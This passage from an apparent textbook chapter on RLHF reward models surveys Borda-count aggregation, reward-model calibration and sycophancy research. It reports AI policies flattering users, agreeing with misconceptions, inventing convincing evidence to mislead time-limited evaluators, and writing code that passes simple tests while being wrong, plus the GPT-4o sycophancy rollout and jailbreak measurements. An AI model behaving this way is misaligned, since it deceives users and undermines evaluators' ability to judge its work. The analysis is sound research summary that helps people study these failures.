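The answer about the grant has the highest average value and the lowest score. Raising its value to low-income raters from 20 to 2,000 would not change its score, because they would still pick it in the same comparisons.

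The share of comparisons that an answer wins is its *Borda count*, the quantity behind the voting rule of that name. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that scores fitted to pooled comparisons rank answers by Borda count, provided that every pair comes up equally often and the network can give any answer any score. Apart from a small regularisation term, the best fit satisfies this condition for every answer $a$:

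$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma\big(\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)\big)=\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the fitted score and $p(a,b)$ is the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. The left side adds up how often the model predicts $a$ will win, and the right side adds up how often $a$ actually wins. Since the left side grows with $a$'s score, an answer that wins more often must score higher.

Voting theorists know this rule's weaknesses well. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that it can pass over an option that beats every other option head-to-head, as it did with answer B in the earlier example of B, R and G. It also gives raters a reason to lie, since a rater who wants one answer to win can help it by voting against its strongest rival in every comparison, even when the rival is the better answer. The analogy with elections is limited because an election has a fixed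 list of candidates, while a language model has a practically endless range of answers and changes as developers collect more data.

Pooling preserves the order of the average values if raters' disagreements follow the same pattern around every answer. It can get the order wrong when disagreement is concentrated on particular answers, as it is with the grant. A better way of fitting the scores would not solve this, because it is impossible in general to tell from comparisons with hidden context which answer has the higher average value, even with unlimited data, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove.

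The average is not necessarily the right target. The Borda count in effect replaces each rater's value for an answer with its percentile among all the answers, which gives strong feelings less weight. That hurts the low-income students in this example. But a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be quite dangerous, as the paper notes.

Annotators' instructions can also be hidden context. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, half of the comparisons record which answer was more helpful and half record which was less harmful, but a reward model trained on both halves gets no label showing which standard applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts. One trained only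 on the harmlessness half did so for 3.7%, but predicted helpfulness judgements no better than chance. The model trained on both halves preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of the prompts.

They propose a model that outputs a distribution of values for each answer, so that conflicting standards show up as a wide spread. In one version, the prompt and answer explained 89% of the variation in value on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. To be cautious, a developer can then rank answers by the low end of each distribution. When another version was used this way, the harmful answer ranked higher on 13.4% of jailbreak prompts, down from 32.1%, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%.

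### Leanings that enter the score

Raters can disagree, but they can also share a leaning, such as one toward longer answers. Longer answers are often more complete, so they win many comparisons on merit, and a network can lower its loss by giving some credit for length itself. Wen and colleagues cite work by Singhal and colleagues (2023), in which a policy trained against a reward model of Stack Exchange votes came to write longer, lower-quality answers. They also cite evidence that people approve flawed answers more readily when the answers are verbose.

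*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) examined which features of an answer predict human preference. GPT-4 compared the answers in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3% of unseen human choices, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Answers that matched the user's beliefs or were more truthful were more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

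The team then tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. This probably overstates how much agreement raises the score, because each persuasive answer was the best of 4,096 samples and the bare corrections gave no reasons. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the persuasive answers, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who could not look anything up also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, so collecting more labels of the same kind might not help.

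*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a larger analysis from Meta, suggests that the leaning is weaker and less widespread. To separate deserved from undeserved agreement, the study used a language model to grade how far each answer sided with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

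| Comparisons | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The labels came from different groups of people. HH-RLHF used crowdworkers who judged answers as if they had written the requests. Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users of a public website, and Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to capture diverse values. For invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena voters clearly favoured answers that validated the claim, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured answers that resisted it. Reward models trained on these two datasets could both be called models of human preferences, but they would predict the preferences of different populations in different roles.

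If most users in a dataset are right, raters will often prefer answers that agree with the user, and the reward model may learn that agreement is good in general. Replacing raters with a rubric doesn't remove this risk. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with rubrics that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with rubrics that suppressed those values. The team chose these values because they were likely to have this effect.

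Sycophancy in a finished policy also has sources other than the score. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, and best-of-n sampling with Claude 2's reward model reduced two of the three kinds they measured. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) links sycophancy to a general tendency of language models to adopt claims from their context. When a user's belief conflicted with a seemingly reliable source in the same prompt, the models' answers agreed with the source more often than with the user.

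Some leanings in the score come from the pretrained language model rather than from raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work had used this method on two reward models that the same developer trained on the same comparisons. The Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Across the 2026 study's 54 prompts, the Llama-based models leaned towards words about achievement and ability, and the Gemma-based models towards words about relationships. The original language models showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words.

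To test the cause, Christian and colleagues trained reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Closing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A Qwen-based model still differed from both after that many comparisons, and two public reward models trained with a method that preserves more of the base differed strikingly after more than 630,000. One-word answers to odd questions are far from what raters normally compare, so they are a good test of what determines a reward model's scores when its training comparisons offer little guidance.

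### Approval and correctness

If raters can't check an answer in the time they have, a policy can win more approval without becoming more accurate. Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF has this effect. In a reading task, a policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The correct answers came from three to five people working without a time limit, so the task compares quick judgement with something close to reflection. In a programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests. A program counted as correct if it passed about 34 tests.

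The researchers trained the reading policy against two reward models, one built from Chatbot Arena votes and one from judgements of similar arguments. They had too little data to train a reward model for programming. Instead, they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had each relied on two or three simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
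|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the reward model built from similar arguments, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after, so the rise was not due to carelessness. The trained policy invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when defending a wrong answer. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running simple tests, which the programs often passed despite being wrong.

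As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained policies on correctness itself. These policies became more accurate and misled people far less when they were wrong, which suggests the reward caused the problem. The policies were small, with about 7 billion parameters. The programming result involved a hand-built imitation of human judgement, but the reading results came from learned reward models and a standard training method.

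A similar gap appeared in ChatGPT in April 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

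The update did well on standard evaluations before release, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy yet and released the update because of the positive signals from users. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how one reply struck one user at that moment, which may be very different from how the user would judge it a month later.

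OpenAI called its account an early assessment and gave no results from training without the new signal, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed. The episode is stronger evidence that approval figures can mislead, because they looked good for behaviour that OpenAI rejected within days. Asking users how much they trusted the model might not have exposed the problem either. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

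### Reward, value and advantage

Even if raters judged perfectly, there would be a further question about which quantity their choices reveal. Reinforcement learning distinguishes reward from two closely related quantities:

- *Reward* rates a single action.
- *Value* is the total reward that a policy can expect from a given situation onwards.
- *Advantage* is how much better an action is than the policy's average action in that situation, counting everything that follows.

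If a chess program gets a reward of 1 for checkmate and 0 for every other move, and it wins 60% of the time from some position, that position has a value of 0.6. If sacrificing the queen there would guarantee a win, the sacrifice earns a reward of 0 but leads to a position with a value of 1, so its advantage is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

In their robotics and Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model that produced a number for every step. To predict a rater's choice between two clips, they added up the numbers in each clip and put the totals into the Bradley–Terry formula. This assumes that the rater doesn't care when during the clip something good happens. They also assumed that raters choose at random 10% of the time, so even a very large difference in reward did not make the predicted choice certain. They then trained the policy to maximize predicted reward over a whole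 episode, which lasts far longer than the clips raters saw.

A language model usually gets one score for a complete answer. If the episode ends there, there is no future reward to count, so the value of a prompt is the average score of the policy's answers to it. The advantage of an answer is its score minus that average. In the earlier example, the answers that scored 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 have advantages of 1, 0, −0.5 and −0.5.

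PPO estimates this average with a separate network called the critic, or value function. Ouyang and colleagues started the critic from the reward model's weights, but the two networks predict different things. The reward model learns from human comparisons, scores finished answers and stays fixed while the policy trains. The critic learns from the rewards the policy receives, and at each token it predicts how much reward is still to come if the current policy finishes the answer.

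Halfway through a reply about the South African president, for example, the critic's prediction depends partly on the chance that the policy will name the wrong person. As the policy improves at such questions, the critic's prediction for the prompt should rise, while the reward model's score for any particular answer stays the same. Errors in the reward model change what the policy learns to do, while errors in the critic mainly make learning slower or less stable.

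### Whether comparisons reveal reward or advantage

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues doubt that people judge clips by adding up the reward in them. They describe two clips of a car near a brick wall. One ends with the car speeding towards the wall, just before a serious crash. In the other, the car scrapes the wall but avoids a crash. Only the scrape incurs a penalty within the clip, so the clip that ends before the crash has the higher total reward. Most people would presumably prefer the clip with the scrape.

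Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge by *regret*, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big(\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

where $V^*$ is the value of a situation under the best possible policy. Imagine a robot that loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a total reward of −2. The steps towards the goal have a regret of 0. The steps away have a regret of 4, because the robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back.

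A clip's regret is the negative of the sum of its actions' optimal advantages. The optimal advantage compares an action with the best one available, whereas the advantage used in PPO compares it with the current policy's average. If people choose clips with low regret, a network trained on their choices learns the optimal advantage, even if its developers call the output reward.

In an experiment with human judgements of a simple grid world, the regret model predicted people's choices better than total reward did and led to better policies. But it assumes that raters can recognise good decisions, which is less likely in fields they don't know well. People also sometimes judge outcomes instead of decisions. Someone might prefer a clip in which a person buys a lottery ticket and wins, even though buying it was a bad bet. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that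 training or interface design can influence which they do.

In a follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ask what happens when developers treat advantage as reward. If the learned advantages are exact, the mistake doesn't change which policies are best. In every situation, the best actions have an advantage of 0 and all others have a negative advantage. When these advantages are used as rewards, a policy's total reward is at most 0, and it reaches 0 only if the policy chooses a best action every time.

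The mistake can even speed up learning, because each action's long-term consequences are already included in its immediate reward. This might help explain why agents trained on human feedback sometimes outperformed agents trained on the true reward in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. They suggested at the time that people might be providing a "better-shaped reward".

Learned advantages are not exact, however, and comparisons between clips of equal length do not determine their zero point, as with whole answers. A policy may go round in circles to collect reward and never finish the task if the learned advantage of every step is 0.1 too high, or end an episode too early if it is 0.1 too low.

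Knox and colleagues compared two uses of the learned function in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. One treated it as a reward to accumulate, and the other took the action with the highest advantage at each step. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, they could predict which use would do better from whether moving in a loop earned or lost reward and whether the task should end. Adding clips that continue after the end of an episode, with no further reward, moved the zero point closer to its correct value but not all the way.

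Total reward and regret predict the same choice when a language model answers a single prompt, because the two answers being compared start from the same prompt and each ends the episode. In a longer conversation, the predictions can differ. A clarifying question may be of little immediate use but lead to a much better answer on the next turn, and a rater may give it credit for that.

Developers of systems such as ChatGPT have nevertheless trained the model on each reply as if the conversation ended there. Knox and colleagues point out that this practice is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because it ignores the rest of the conversation. The practice makes sense if the score is an advantage, because choosing the reply with the highest advantage on each turn is also best for the conversation as a whole.

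The mistake could become harmful if a developer added up scores over many turns. Comparisons don't fix the overall level of scores for each prompt, so a policy trained on the total could gain reward by steering users towards topics whose scores happen to be high, or by keeping the conversation going.

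## Whether the predicted probabilities can be trusted

The Bradley–Terry formula turns any gap between two scores into a probability, whether or not the scores are any good. A gap of 1.39, for example, always becomes 80%. A reward model is *calibrated* if raters' choices match these probabilities. Among all the pairs where it predicts an 80% preference, raters should choose the favoured answer 80% of the time, and the same should hold for every other percentage. The condition, as *RewardUQ* (2026) states it, is

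$$P\big(y_1\succ y_2\,\big|\,\hat p=p\big)=p\qquad\text{for every }p\text{ from 0 to 1}$$

where $\hat p$ is the reward model's predicted probability that a rater prefers $y_1$.

### Calibration, accuracy and the size of the error

Ranking accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher score. If a developer multiplies every score by ten, accuracy stays the same, but a prediction of 82% becomes a near certainty. Conversely, a reward model that gives every answer the same score predicts 50% for every pair, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in choosing between answers.

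The usual measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort the pairs into bins by predicted probability, compare the average prediction in each bin with the frequency observed there, and average the differences, weighting each bin by its share of the pairs:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{observed}(B_m)-\text{predicted}(B_m)\,\big|$$

Here is an example with 1,000 pairs and two bins:

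| Predicted probability for the favoured answer | Pairs | Average prediction | Raters agreed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–80% | 600 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 80–100% | 400 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. The accuracy is 71%, while the average prediction is 78%, so this reward model is overconfident.

Preference datasets usually list the chosen answer first, which can distort the calculation. If researchers only measure how often the first answer won, they get 100% in every bin, and even a perfect reward model looks badly underconfident. *RewardUQ* therefore counts each pair in both orders. The table avoids the problem because it shows how often the higher-scoring answer won, and counting both orders would give the same 0.07.

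*Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a paper on calibrating process reward models, points out another weakness of expected calibration error. A model that always predicts the average success rate scores zero, because all its predictions fall in one bin and match the average there. Such a model does not get a perfect *Brier score*, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 or 0). In the example above, if every prediction equals its bin's average, the Brier score is 0.206. Always predicting 50% would give a worse score, 0.25, despite having a calibration error of zero.

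### Why a single score has no probability attached

Calibration is a property of predictions about pairs of answers. Comparisons don't determine the overall level of scores for each prompt, so a score of 2.0 on its own doesn't give the probability that a rater will like the answer or that it is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that some uses, such as deciding whether to block an answer as unsafe, need a probability for a single answer. For these, developers have to add a calibration layer that converts scores into probabilities.

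A simple layer of this kind is a logistic curve, $\sigma(ar+b)$, fitted to answers that experts have marked as acceptable or unacceptable. With $a=1$ and $b=-1$, a score of $r=2.0$ becomes a 73% chance of being acceptable. The constant $b$ sets the zero point that the scores lack, but it is the same for every prompt, so the layer will assign low probabilities to good answers on prompts whose scores are generally low.

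*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes this problem as the lack of a trusted threshold for accepting an answer, and tries to solve it during training. Some training answers are labeled good, normal or bad, and training moves the predicted ratings of each labeled answer into the matching part of the scale. The labels had little effect on ranking. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 73.9 on the four benchmarks with them and 74.2 without them.

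### What researchers have measured

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) reported an early study of calibration in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They held back 35% of their comparisons, instead of the usual 5%, to get better statistics. They plotted how often raters chose the higher-scoring answer at each gap in scores, and compared the result with the probabilities predicted by the logistic curve. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated. Those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, meaning that raters chose the higher-scoring answer a little more often than predicted.

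If a reward model is well calibrated, raters should prefer a trained policy's answer about 73% of the time when it scores 1 point higher than the original policy's answer. Bai and colleagues say this holds only if the answers resemble the training data, the users resemble the raters, and the scores stay within the range that the study covered.

The team also left out every comparison in which the rater expressed only the weakest available preference, so their result applies to pairs on which raters had a fairly clear opinion. On a sample that included the near-ties, the same reward models would probably look overconfident.

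Bai and colleagues found that accuracy was lower on pairs in which both answers scored highly. This could happen even with a well-calibrated reward model, because two excellent answers tend to have similar scores, so the model should predict a probability close to 50% and be right about half the time. Two other reasons they give are more worrying. Good answers may be harder to tell apart, and the training data contains few of them. They also report that calibration gets worse at higher scores, which is where reinforcement learning takes the policy.

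The reward model made its most striking errors on a separate set of comparisons that tested helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It chose the better answer 86% of the time, compared with an average of 75% for people, but it was confidently wrong on three comparisons, all of which involved honesty. In the worst case, someone asks how US presidential elections work. In one answer, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests a web search. The other answer is a fluent explanation with subtle mistakes, including a total of 270 electors (there are 538). The reward model strongly preferred the fluent one. Anthropic's researchers had written that answer, and the reward model had learned only from text written by models, which may explain the error.

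More recently, *RewardUQ* trained many more reward models, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on three preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench. It compared four methods that give a range of uncertainty as well as a score, and all four typically had an expected calibration error below 0.10. The smaller models' predictions clustered around 50%, and the few confident ones were slightly too confident. Larger models were more accurate, but there were diminishing returns from size, which the paper attributes to greater overconfidence.

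These results somewhat overstate calibration, because the team selected training settings partly by requiring a calibration error of 0.05 or less on held-out data from one of the training datasets. RewardBench has one correct answer per pair, so calibration there means that predictions of 80% are correct 80% of the time, which is different from predicting what share of raters would prefer each answer.

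Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of public reward models on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four answers and only one is correct. To get probabilities for four answers, they used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer rankings. An answer's chance of being the best is its strength $e^{r}$ divided by the total strength of all four:

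$$P(y_i\text{ is best})=\frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

Scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give probabilities of 55%, 20%, 12% and 12%. The team pooled these probabilities across prompts, sorted them into ten equal-width bins, and compared each bin's average probability with the share of its answers that were correct. They left out the benchmark's "Ties" category, in which several answers can be correct.

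Well-calibrated reward models also tended to be accurate. The link was strongest for the overall benchmark score, though some models still did well on one measure and less well on the other. Among the individual categories, calibration tracked accuracy most closely for Safety and for Focus, which tests whether an answer addresses the question, and least closely for Math and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality is more gradual in Safety and Focus, so a reward model's confidence can follow it. In mathematics, one small error can make an otherwise excellent solution wrong.

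The link between calibration and accuracy may be partly automatic. If two overconfident models both give their top answers an average probability of 90%, and one is right 85% of the time and the other 70%, their gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5 and 20 percentage points. As *Know What You Don't Know* describes, a model can also have a low calibration error without distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. A reward model that gave all four answers the same score would predict 25% every time, and its calibration error would be zero because exactly a quarter of the answers are correct.

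Thies and colleagues consider an error above 0.1 high for pairwise predictions, and most of the models in *RewardUQ* do not exceed that threshold. But neither study trained a policy against its reward models, and Thies and colleagues leave the effect of miscalibration on trained language models to future work. In robotics, researchers use a reward model's uncertainty to choose which comparison to show a person next. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) reports both calibration and the performance of the resulting policies in that setting.

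### Rescaling the scores after training

If a reward model is too confident everywhere, developers can correct it without retraining. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides every score by the same positive number $T$:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{T}\right)$$

Developers choose the $T$ that best fits the predictions to a held-out set of comparisons. Suppose a gap of 3 gives a prediction of 95%, but raters choose the favoured answer only 82% of the time. Dividing the gap by $T=2$ reduces it to 1.5, which lowers the prediction to 82%.

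Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant doesn't change how the answers rank, so accuracy stays the same and best-of-$n$ sampling picks the same answers. It does affect reinforcement learning, where halving the scores has the same effect as doubling the KL coefficient $\beta$.

Dividing every gap by the same $T$ cannot correct errors that vary with the size of the gap. If the reward model was overconfident at a gap of 3 but accurate at a gap of 1, then $T=2$ corrects the prediction at 3 but lowers the prediction at 1 from an accurate 73% to 62%. Developers can instead fit a curve that adjusts each size of gap separately. If the curve always rises, the favoured answer in each pair stays the same.

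However, a curve that shrinks large score gaps more than small ones can make the gaps inconsistent. For three responses A, B and C, the gap between A and C may no longer equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, so no set of scores fits all three. The new probabilities may be useful for deciding which pairs to send to a human reviewer, but they no longer come from a score that a policy could be trained to raise.

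### Errors that cancel out on average

Even a perfect result on the calibration test can hide large errors. In the following example, a reward model predicts 80% for all 1,000 pairs:

| Main advantage of the favoured answer | Pairs | Predicted | Raters agreed | Correct score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is more accurate | 500 | 80% | 95% | 2.94 |
| It is longer | 500 | 80% | 65% | 0.62 |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 80% | 80% | – |

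The expected calibration error is zero because the average of 95% and 65% equals the predicted 80%. Thies and colleagues illustrate the same effect with two kinds of weather forecast. Each gives a 30% chance of rain, but it rains 20% of the time after one and 40% after the other. Rescaling the scores would not help the reward model in the table, because both groups have the same predicted gap of 1.39 and any adjustment to the gap would change both predictions by the same amount.

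The errors stop cancelling when the mix of answers changes. Training gives the policy the same increase in score for either improvement, although the increase for length is more than twice what raters' choices justify. If the policy can make its answers longer more easily than it can make them more accurate, its samples will more often differ in length. Once they differ only in length, the reward model still predicts that raters will prefer the longer answer 80% of the time, but they prefer it only 65% of the time. The calibration error has risen from 0 to 0.15 without any change to the reward model.

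A reward model can look well calibrated overall and still fail badly on a particular kind of answer, as shown by the confident mistakes about honesty that Bai and colleagues found. Such answers may be too rare in the test data to affect the average calibration error. Developers can calculate the error separately for long answers, refusals or answers that flatter the user, but only if they thought of the group in advance and have enough labelled examples of it.

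### Matching the split among raters

A reward model might predict an 80% chance that a rater will prefer one answer over another for two different reasons. Nearly all raters might prefer the same answer, but the model is uncertain which one. Or the model might have good evidence that raters split 80 to 20. The ordinary calibration test doesn't distinguish between these cases because it averages over many pairs.

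Many datasets collect several judgements for each pair of answers but store only the majority's choice. If 70% of people prefer an answer, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will prefer it 78% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% as more raters are added. A reward model trained on these labels can therefore be perfectly calibrated when predicting the majority's choice but overconfident when predicting an individual's choice.

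Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose a stricter requirement called *pairwise calibration*. They replace the single reward model with a small set of reward models, each with a weight. Each one votes for the answer it scores higher, and the weighted share of votes should match the share of raters on every pair. The error is the average squared difference between the two shares:

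$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat p(x,y_1,y_2)-p^{*}(x,y_1,y_2)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\hat p$ is the weighted share of reward models that score $y_1$ higher, and $p^{*}$ is the share of people who prefer $y_1$. If 70% of people prefer $y_1$, a single reward model has a squared error of at least 0.09 because its $\hat p$ must be 0 or 1. Two reward models with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would have no error on that pair if only the first scored $y_1$ higher.

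This lower limit exists because the method counts votes. A single Bradley–Terry model could also match the split by giving the answers a score gap that implies 70%. Halpern and colleagues use only the order of the scores because they intend to train a separate policy on each reward model, and they expect the policies to depend largely on that order. Training a policy on a single score would push it towards the answer that 70% of people prefer, even if the score represented the 30% minority correctly. With several policies, a system could show users a range of answers, let them choose a policy, or choose a policy at random according to the weights.

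Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is computationally intractable in general, but Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set can come close. The number of reward models needed grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the squared error a developer will accept, and does not depend on the number of raters. They also prove that developers can remove extreme reward models without losing much calibration.

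To build such a set, the team trained one reward model on the shares of raters, then trained each additional one on the remaining errors. They tested the method with Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on four datasets with several judgements per pair. The majority's average share ranged from 63% in one dataset to 84% in another. Sets of two to four reward models had a lower error on new prompts than any single reward model could achieve by voting. The improvement tapered off at around six models.

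The labels limit how precisely anyone can measure this. One dataset had about four raters per pair. If the true split is 60 to 40, the share among four random raters varies enough that even a perfect set of reward models would appear to have an average squared error of 0.06. Another dataset used scores from models instead of human judgements. The method also cannot recover the real groups behind a disagreement, because many different populations would produce the same splits.

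Even if a reward model correctly predicts how raters split on every pair of answers, it can be wrong about how many raters like each answer best. In an example adapted from Thies and colleagues, a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them C, B, A, and the rest are spread evenly over the other four orders. Raters are divided 50–50 on every pair, so a Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score. It predicts that each answer is the favourite of a third of raters, but B is the favourite of only a sixth.

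### The policy's own confidence

Researchers also call the policy calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Either the reward model or the policy can be calibrated without the other. If raters prefer confident answers, including wrong ones, a reward model could predict this perfectly, and a policy trained on its scores would learn to sound more certain than it should.

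Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models prefer answers that state high confidence. They made two copies of each answer from RewardBench and added a random confidence rating to each copy, from 7 to 10 on one and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even for answers the benchmark had marked as worse. When the better answer had a low rating and the worse answer a high one, the models ranked the worse answer higher much more often than before the ratings were added.

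The policies showed a matching pattern on multiple-choice questions that require common sense. Language models gave a wide range of confidence ratings before preference training, but afterwards their ratings were mostly near the top of the scale. This happened both with PPO and with direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. One changes the reward model. They trained it further on answers with confidence ratings, so that it learned to prefer a high rating on an answer that raters had chosen and a low rating on one they had rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during training:

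$$R=\hat r+2\,(\hat r-\bar r)\,(s-0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the answer's score without its confidence rating, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If the average is 1, an answer that scores 2 gets a reward of 2.8 with a stated confidence of 0.9, but only 1.2 with a stated confidence of 0.1. An answer that scores 0 gets −0.8 with a stated confidence of 0.9 and 0.8 with a stated confidence of 0.1, so expressing doubt gets the higher reward.

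Both remedies reduced the policies' calibration error on six sets of questions, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved. On school mathematics problems, retraining the reward model lowered a Llama policy's calibration error by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points. When the team asked for confidence ratings during training but kept the original reward model, calibration was worse than with either remedy, which supports the view that the reward model was responsible.

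The adjusted reward treats an answer as good if its score is above the recent average across prompts. This assumes that scores from different prompts are on the same scale, which comparisons don't support very well. On a prompt with unusually high scores, the policy would earn more reward by being confident even when its answer was wrong.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether rewarding flattery has a similar effect. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model received 1 point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, lost 1 point for contradicting it, and received up to half a point more for language that sounded certain. Sahoo then measured the probabilities the model gave to the options in 1,000 multiple-choice questions, rather than any confidence it stated in words.

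The expected calibration error rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers produced an error of 0.099. Sahoo thinks stronger training might produce the "collapse" in the title, but the experiment did not show one. The model may have been hard to influence, since it had corrected the planted mistake in two of three sample prompts before training. The reward was also a fixed rule written for the experiment, so the result is weak evidence of what a reward model trained on human preferences would do.

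Sahoo also rescaled the probabilities afterwards, using a method that adjusts each option separately and can therefore change which one ranks first. On 800 of the questions, this reduced the calibration error by 40–64% and raised accuracy by 1.5 to 3 percentage points. After rescaling, the error was 0.042 for the flattery-trained model, 0.037 for the model fine-tuned on correct answers, and 0.060 for the original model, which had received neither kind of training. The gap between the first two is little evidence of lasting harm, because the original model had a higher error than both, though Sahoo interprets the gap as damage that rescaling could not repair.

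## The policy a reward model implies, and the reward model a policy implies

A short formula gives the single best policy for a given set of scores, a reference policy and a penalty for moving away from that reference. The formula can also be inverted, so that a policy and its reference yield scores for which that policy would have been the best choice. This lets developers train a policy on comparisons without building a separate reward model.

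### The best policy for a given score

For a single prompt $x$, RLHF with a KL penalty looks for the policy with the highest average score after subtracting a charge for drift:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

To get the best policy, multiply each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divide by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 1:

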